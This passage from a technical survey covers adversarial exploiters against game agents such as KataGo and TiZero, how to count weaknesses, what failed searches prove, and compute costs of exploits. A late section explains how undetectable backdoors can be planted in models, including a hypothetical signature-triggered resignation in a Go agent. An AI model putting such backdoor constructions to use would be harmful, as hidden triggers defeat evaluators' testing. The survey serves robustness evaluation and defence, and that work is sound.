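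The 2-meter rule determines how many exploits the method reports. A larger radius would merge some of them, and a flaw that three types of shot can exploit may be counted three times. Fuchs and colleagues argue that the rule is an advantage because a game tester can understand and adjust it without knowing reinforcement learning. They do not record a pattern that scores on fewer than 10 percent of attempts, so that a later run can try the same shot again and perhaps learn it properly.

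Another approach gives each exploiter a different target from the start. In *AED* (2025), language models write three reward functions for attacks on driving agents, each aimed at failures on a different side of the car (left, right or rear). Three runs with these rewards found all three kinds of failure or came close, while three runs with one handmade reward usually found one or two. The test favors the method because the researchers had named the three kinds in advance.

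### Quality-diversity search

*Quality-diversity search* looks for many good solutions of different kinds at once. A popular version, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into a grid of cells and keeps the best one found in each cell. A new solution competes only with the one already in its cell, so a modest exploit of an unusual kind can stay in the collection.

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used MAP-Elites to test TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. Their method, MADRID, does not train an opponent. It searches for arrangements of the players and the ball from which TiZero plays badly. Its grid has 160 areas of the field for the ball and 51 *reference players*, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three bots built into the game. This makes 8,160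 cells. After filling cells with random arrangements, MADRID repeats the following steps:

1. Pick an arrangement from the grid and move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
2. Play from there for up to 128 time steps, once with the reference player against TiZero and once with TiZero against itself. Do this four times. A goal scores 1 for the side that scores it and −1 for the other.
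3. Subtract TiZero's average score from the reference player's. Keep the new arrangement if the difference is larger than that of the one in its cell.

If $\theta$ is the arrangement, $\rho$ the reference player and $\pi$ TiZero, the difference is an estimate of

$$u_\theta(\rho,\pi) - u_\theta(\pi,\pi).$$

This difference is what one side gains by replacing TiZero with the reference player, so it is a lower bound on that side's part of NashConv in a short game that starts from $\theta$. If the true difference is 1, TiZero's exploitability in that game is at least 0.5.

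In about 90 percent of the arrangements MADRID found, the weaker reference player did better than TiZero, and in about 70 percent it scored a goal. From random arrangements, TiZero did slightly better than the reference players on average, so the search was necessary to find these weaknesses.

Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the worst cases and described what went wrong, which gives a developer more to work with than a single win rate. TiZero passed to offside teammates, shot into its own goal, and tried to score from narrow angles when it could have moved to a better position or passed. It always sprinted, and three of its defenders could not stop an opponent who ran slowly past them with the ball.

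The results do not bound TiZero's exploitability in a full match, which lasts 3,000 steps, because an opponent may be unable to bring about these arrangements. The differences are also somewhat inflated, since each cell keeps the highest of many averages, each taken over only four repetitions.

*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) classes MADRID among methods that search only one side of a contest, which is enough to test a frozen victim. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) describes a method that searches for varied strategies on both sides, which is better suited to exploring a game than to testing one agent.

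### Counting distinct weaknesses

Two exploits may rely on different weaknesses or on the same one. To find out, researchers can compare how the exploits behave, see which victims each one beats, or fix the weakness behind one and test whether the other still works.

Comparing behavior is the easiest way to count distinct weaknesses, but the count depends on the categories. For example, *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) looks for flaws in models that grade mathematical reasoning, using a grid of five kinds of edit in five sizes. The search can report up to 25 attacks, but some may exploit the same flaw, and the grid has no cell for kinds of edit the researchers did not think of.

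Victims can be compared by playing every exploiter against several of them. If one exploiter beats only victims 1 and 2 and another beats only victims 2 and 3, the two exploiters probably rely on different weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues played 12 exploiters against ten versions of KataGo from their rounds of attack and defense. Exploiters usually beat versions older than their own victim. With at least 16 visits, most versions beat exploiters from earlier rounds.

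An exploiter may also lose because it cannot set up its trap against an unfamiliar victim. The gift exploiter did poorly against older KataGo networks, but KataGo's developer found that those networks misjudge the same positions, so they probably have the weakness too.

Repairing the victim gives stronger evidence about whether two exploits, A and B, share a cause. Researchers train the victim against A until A fails, then test B. If B still wins, the repair did not remove the weakness behind it. If B also fails, they need to train its exploiter further against the repaired victim before concluding that A and B share a cause, because the repair may only have disrupted B's usual way of reaching the position it exploits.

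By this test the gift and cyclic exploits are distinct, since KataGo was still vulnerable to the gift exploit after a year of training on cyclic positions. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both kinds of exploit to its training. The May 2024 network won all 200 of its games against the gift exploiter at 512 visits, and the cyclic exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent. Because both kinds of positions were added together, these results can't show whether fixing the gift exploit alone would have affected the cyclic one. A newly trained cyclic exploiter then won 56 percent of games against the May network at 65,536 visits.

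The cyclic exploits are harder to count. Judged by behavior, they are one weakness, because a person who has learned to stop one can stop practically all of them. But KataGo's repairs against one version repeatedly failed against the next, so they count as many under the repair test. Tseng and colleagues treat them as a single class and consider KataGo's failure to generalize between versions part of the problem to be fixed.

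### Training the victim against many opponents

Training against a varied population might remove many weaknesses at once. Some versions of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) therefore reward variety when they add a new strategy. In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), the algorithm usually adds a best response, but with probability $\lambda$ it adds the strategy that most increases

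$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I - (MM^\top + I)^{-1}\big).$$

Each row of $M$ lists one strategy's payoffs against the opponents, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Two strategies that both have payoffs $(1,0)$ score 0.67, while two with payoffs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ score 1. A near-copy of an existing strategy therefore adds little to the score.

*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) criticizes earlier diversity measures because a strategy can differ from the others without being useful. It proposes *population exploitability*, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population's strategies can reach. In rock-paper-scissors, the least exploitable mixture of rock and paper plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, so a population of those two strategies has a population exploitability of 1/3. Adding scissors reduces this to zero, while adding a strategy that always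 resigns makes the population more varied but leaves the figure at 1/3.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, use population exploitability to choose which strategy to add to the population. They train several candidate responses, estimate the population's exploitability with each one included, and keep the candidate that lowers it most. On equal budgets, this method produced less exploitable results than earlier PSRO methods and added far fewer strategies.

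In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested a simpler population by training new exploiters against the finished agents. Each of these victims had trained against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random seeds. Every opponent trained for as long as the victim, so the total training was $n+1$ times the victim's own. For each setting, they trained five victims for 25 million steps and three PPO exploiters against each victim.

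In Laser Tag, two players try to hit each other with beams of light on a grid. The game is symmetric, so an exploiter whose average score is above zero has found a weakness. Exploiters reached that point after fewer than 15 million steps on average against victims from ordinary self-play, and needed almost twice as many against victims that had trained with 80 opponents. Training with 80 opponents therefore made weaknesses slower to find, but it used about 80 times as much compute.

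It is less clear that exploitability fell. When Czempin and Gleave continued training the exploiters to 50 million steps, those facing the population-trained victims won on average. The exploiters facing self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps, so by the end the self-play victims looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave suspect that exploiter training is less stable against self-play victims. The exploiters' earlier wins still give lower bounds on exploitability despite the later decline.

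In their other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to infer it by watching. Exploiters could not beat self-play victims until Czempin and Gleave added a channel for sending any of 50 meaningless symbols, which a good player would ignore. Training against two opponents then made the victim much more robust, but training against 16 worked no better than training against two.

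Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game has, and that Simple Push has only a few. They also ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if training made them as different from one another as possible. This seems plausible given the hockey results, where 20 exploiters with different seeds learned only two ways to score.

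## What it shows when no exploit is found

When every exploiter loses, the lower bound on the victim's exploitability stays at zero. The failure can still be evidence against an exploit. The strength of that evidence depends on the search's *detection rate*, the probability that it would have found an exploit if the victim had one.

### The inference in numbers

Let $E$ be the claim that the victim has an exploit of a stated size, such as one that wins at least 75 percent of games. Let $p$ be the probability of $E$ before the search and $d$ the detection rate. If researchers confirm every apparent exploit in enough fresh games, a victim without one will almost always produce a failed search. Bayes' rule then gives

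$$\Pr(E \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose an exploit is as likely as not to exist before the search, so $p = 0.5$. If the search has a detection rate of 90 percent, a failed search lowers the probability to $0.05/(0.05+0.5)$, or 9 percent. If the detection rate is 10 percent, the probability falls only to $0.45/(0.45+0.5)$, or 47 percent. The exploiter may have lost every game in both cases, and playing more games with it would not change either figure.

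Repeating a search with the same method helps less than it seems to. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an exploit exists, and a training method has a 50 percent chance per run of detecting half of all possible weaknesses but never detects the other half. Its detection rate for a single run is 25 percent. Finding nothing in ten independent searches with that rate would lower the probability of an exploit to 5 percent, but finding nothing in ten runs of this method lowers it only to 33 percent, and further runs barely change it. A different method could lower it further.

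Researchers can estimate a detection rate by running the same search on victims with planted weaknesses, or on old victims with known exploits. Both estimates are probably too high for a new victim, since they come from weaknesses that people have already planted or found.

The claim $E$ is more useful if it covers only exploits that an opponent could find with a given amount of computation. Almost any Go program has a losing line somewhere, so $p$ is close to 1 if $E$ covers every possible exploit. With $p = 0.99$, even a search with a 90 percent detection rate that finds nothing only lowers the probability of $E$ to 91 percent.

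### Defended versions of KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using cyclic positions to start some of its self-play games, 0.08 percent at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The December 2023 network never lost to the original cyclic exploiter, but this was a very weak test because the network had trained on positions from that exploiter's strategy. After Tseng and colleagues retrained the exploiter, it won 92 percent of games, and it still won 27 percent when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

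The May 2024 network beat the exploiters of its predecessor almost every time. But after another 293 days of training on a V100 GPU, an older cyclic exploiter won 75 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits. The exploiter's win rate was still rising when the team stopped the run to save compute.

Cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the shape of the group inside it and the number of empty points next to each group. They rarely come up in self-play, so a network can learn to handle some and still misjudge many others. Learning to beat one exploiter is therefore weak evidence that the network can beat the next.

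Three exploiters trained against the KataGo network that went through nine rounds of attack and defense, and only one worked well against heavy search. Two won 81 and 91 percent of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. The one that won 81 percent had trained with less than 5 percent of the victim's compute. The third, from the ninth round, still won 42 percent at 65,536 visits. A team that had trained only the other two could easily have concluded that the victim was safe at 4,096 visits.

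All three exploiters trained against the victim at no more than 512 visits, so that limit cannot explain why only one succeeded. The successful exploiter had started from the previous round's exploiter and had the most training, but Tseng and colleagues could not establish which factor mattered. One success in three runs suggests a detection rate of about a third, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 to 91 percent.

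### Exploiters that got stuck

The fifth, sixth and eighth victims in those nine rounds looked robust until the ninth exploiter beat them. Training never got past 32 visits against the fifth victim, or past 16 against the sixth and eighth. The runs against the sixth and eighth were also short, at about 300 GPU-days each, compared with 1,005 for the ninth.

Tseng and colleagues think the earlier exploiters had settled on the first approach that worked a little and kept refining it. They acknowledge that these victims may have taken longer to exploit, but it's impossible to tell from the failed runs whether that or bad luck in training was the cause.

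In the seventh round, the team planned to stop training the exploiter after 200 million steps, but its win rate began to rise faster at 190 million, so they continued to 372 million. If the improvement had come a little later, the seventh victim might have looked robust too.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 conference version of this work tests no KataGo network later than May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, but the team did not attack them because its software could not run them without extra work. The lack of an attack is therefore no evidence that the larger networks are robust.

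KataGo has since changed its network design. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, describes new KataGo networks built on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. They were available by early August 2026. The company reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often, but only in ordinary games.

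An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that transformers remove the cyclic weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go agent with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches. Without retraining, the original cyclic exploiter won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained exploiter won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, where the agent plays at least as well as the best humans. However, this agent was much smaller than KataGo and had never trained on cyclic positions.

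Four networks had some defense or a new design: the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, the nine-round network and the transformer. Each lost most of its games to a new exploiter while using at least 4,096 visits. A starting probability of 80 percent that the latest KataGo network is exploitable therefore seems reasonable. If a method that finds an exploit in one third of exploitable networks failed against it, that probability would fall only to 73 percent.

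A recent human victory over KataGo gives no bound on the program's exploitability in even games. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. But Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. In the second game, Shin followed good handicap strategy and tried to protect his lead by playing out large standard sequences early, which left less of the board to fight over.

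A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by playing chaotic moves that look weak. He said this works even after giving the program nine extra stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His description fits the cyclic exploit, but the report doesn't give the program's version or how much search it used, so it is weak evidence about KataGo's newest networks.

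### How much computation an exploit takes

A Go program can be useful even if a perfect opponent would beat it. In practice, it matters more whether anyone is likely to find a way to beat it, and an exploit matters less if finding it takes more computation than any attacker would use. This is a reason to measure training-compute robustness, the least computation needed to train a winning opponent. A failed search with a known compute budget can support the claim that a program's robustness exceeds that budget, if the search had a good chance of finding exploits that require no more computation than that.

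The table gives the compute, in V100 GPU-days, used to train exploiters that won more than half their games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The last column excludes the compute used to train the earlier exploiter that each one started from.

| Victim | Win rate | Total cost | Cost of the last run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, 2022 | 97% | 2,223 | 2,223 |
| December 2023 network | 65% | 4,476 | 1,098 |
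| May 2024 network | 75% | 3,671 | 293 |
| Nine-round network | 59% | 7,337 | 1,005 |

The exploits of the defended networks took 1.7 to 3.3 times as much compute as the original, counting all earlier training, and won less often. In *Beyond the Board*, Tseng and colleagues likewise conclude that the defenses made exploits harder to find. But when the nine-round network used 256 visits of search, an exploiter passed a 60 percent win rate against it after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original exploiter had against the undefended network.

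These amounts of training are only upper limits on what an attacker needs, and better methods can reduce them. The exploiter trained against the May 2024 network also won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The exploiter trained against the December network won 27 percent, although its last run had taken almost four times as long. So the December network was easier to exploit than the first attempt had suggested.

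Another objection is that only one attacker has to pay for training. FAR AI notes that an amateur can copy the original cyclic strategy and that it works against other strong Go programs. A human expert has also reproduced exploits of the defended networks. Once somebody publishes an exploit, the cost of training it no longer protects the victim. People can also find variants without training anything, and online players contributed some of the cyclic positions that KataGo's developer used to defend it. A developer should therefore compare the cost of an exploit with the budget of the best-funded person who might look for one, not a typical opponent's.

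After an exploit is published, the defender has one advantage, because learning to beat a fixed exploiter takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, attack took 5,114 GPU-days and defense took 282. A developer who can update every copy of an agent may therefore be able to close the exploit quickly. But the victims in those rounds rarely reached a 100 percent win rate even against the exploiter they had trained on, and copies that nobody updates remain vulnerable.

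### What can bound exploitability from above

To prove that exploitability is low, a calculation has to cover everything an opponent could do. Computing an exact best response does this. When the victim is deterministic and nothing is hidden, the calculation needs to branch only on the exploiter's moves, but even that takes too much computation in most games. With 50 options at each of 20 moves, there are about $10^{34}$ sequences, though many lead to the same positions.

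Solving the whole game is harder still, since neither player's moves are fixed. Go is apparently unsolved even on a 9x9 board. *Opening books* for this board store KataGo's evaluations of early positions. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines thought to be draws are still evaluated as draws in the latest edition. But some other evaluations changed considerably from the 2024 edition, so the stored values were not all exact.

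A *certificate* can prove an upper bound without covering the whole game tree. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020) introduced certificates for general games with several moves and hidden information. The idea is to explore part of the tree, called the *trunk*, and assume the worst about everything beyond it. Let $Z$ be the set of points where the trunk stops. At each point $z$, let $\bar u_1(z)$ be the exploiter's payoff if the game has ended, and otherwise the most that the exploiter could possibly win from there. Then

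$$u_1(b_1(\pi_2),\pi_2) \le \max_{\beta_1}\sum_{z \in Z}\Pr(z \mid \beta_1,\pi_2)\,\bar u_1(z).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary best-response calculation on the smaller tree. Averaging it with the corresponding bound for the other seat gives an upper bound on exploitability.

Certificates can be small when the victim rarely enters the unexplored branches. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the victim's own choices keep the game out of those branches 99.9 percent of the time, whatever the exploiter does. Assuming that the exploiter gets the maximum payoff there raises the bound by at most $0.001 \times 2 = 0.002$. But if the exploiter can force the game into a branch where a win might still be possible, the bound for that seat is 1, which is uninformative because no payoff can be higher. This is usual in Go, where an opponent can choose among hundreds of moves and any unexplored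 position might be a win.

The 2020 paper shows that small certificates exist for some restricted classes of games but not for all. In its experiments, the algorithms certified equilibria in many very large games, and even some infinite ones, after exploring a tiny part of the game tree. These algorithms search for a strategy and its certificate together, whereas researchers who test a frozen neural network need to certify a strategy that has already been trained. The paper leaves open whether there is an easy way to construct the smallest trunk for a given strategy.

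### Weaknesses that no efficient search can find

Some weaknesses may be practically impossible to find with any search that anyone could run. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant such a weakness in a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Their most general method uses a *digital signature*, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered classifier gives whatever answer the key holder wants if part of its input is a valid signature, and otherwise behaves normally. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, unless they can forge signatures.

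The proof concerns classifiers, but the same construction would work for an agent in a long game. Suppose a Go agent reads some of its opponent's moves as a signature on the earlier part of the game and resigns if the signature is valid. A choice among roughly 300 points carries about 8 bits, so a 512-bit signature takes 64 moves. Someone with the signing key could win every game, so the agent's exploitability is 1, the maximum. An exploiter without the key would do no better than against the original agent, however long it trained. Copying a signature from a finished game would work only if the agent repeated its part of that game, because the signature covers the earlier moves.

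This does not work in very short games, where an exploiter can try every sequence. It also assumes that the researchers cannot read the agent's code, since they could easily spot a signature check in it. Goldwasser and colleagues also have constructions that stay hidden from someone who can see all the weights and the training data, assuming certain problems about lattices or sparse patterns in data are hard to solve. But their proofs for this case cover only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and do not extend to the deep networks that play Go.

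How a weakness gets into an agent also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who can only add examples with chosen labels to a model's training data. Such an attacker can install a secret trigger only if ordinary training can learn it from those examples, in which case a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. This result is of limited help to someone looking for an exploit, because it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make these hard to obtain.

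This doesn't suggest that KataGo has a hidden weakness of this kind. Nobody planted the cyclic weakness, and exploiters found it with a fraction of KataGo's training compute. But the theory means that no efficient test based only on play can rule out every exploit. If a planted weakness is a serious possibility, a failed search barely changes its probability, and checking who trained the agent and how is more useful.

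### What a report of a failed search should state

Readers need enough detail to estimate the detection rate themselves. A report should state:

- The exact victim, including its network version, its visits per move and the rules of the game.
- The size of exploit the search was looking for, and the largest budget an attacker is likely to have.
- The training method, the exploiter's access to the victim, its starting network and every stage of the curriculum, including the most visits the victim used during training.
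- The number of runs, their cost in absolute terms and relative to the victim's training, and the result of every run instead of only the best.
- The learning curves and the reason each run stopped. A run that ended because the money ran out is weaker evidence than one that leveled off.
- How often the same method and budget found planted or previously known weaknesses, or a plain statement that nobody has measured this.
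- Whether the team retrained old exploiters against the new victim or only replayed them.
- The exploiters' win rates with error bars, described as limits on those exploiters and not on the victim's exploitability.

Suppose a team had trained only the two weaker exploiters against the nine-round network. It could have accurately reported that training the exploiters took 1,401 and 2,434 GPU-days, including their starting networks, and that they faced at most 512 visits in training. It could also have reported that both had leveled off, that they won 4 and 5 percent of games at 4,096 visits, and that their detection rate at that level was unknown. But it would have been wrong to claim that the network was robust at 4,096 visits.
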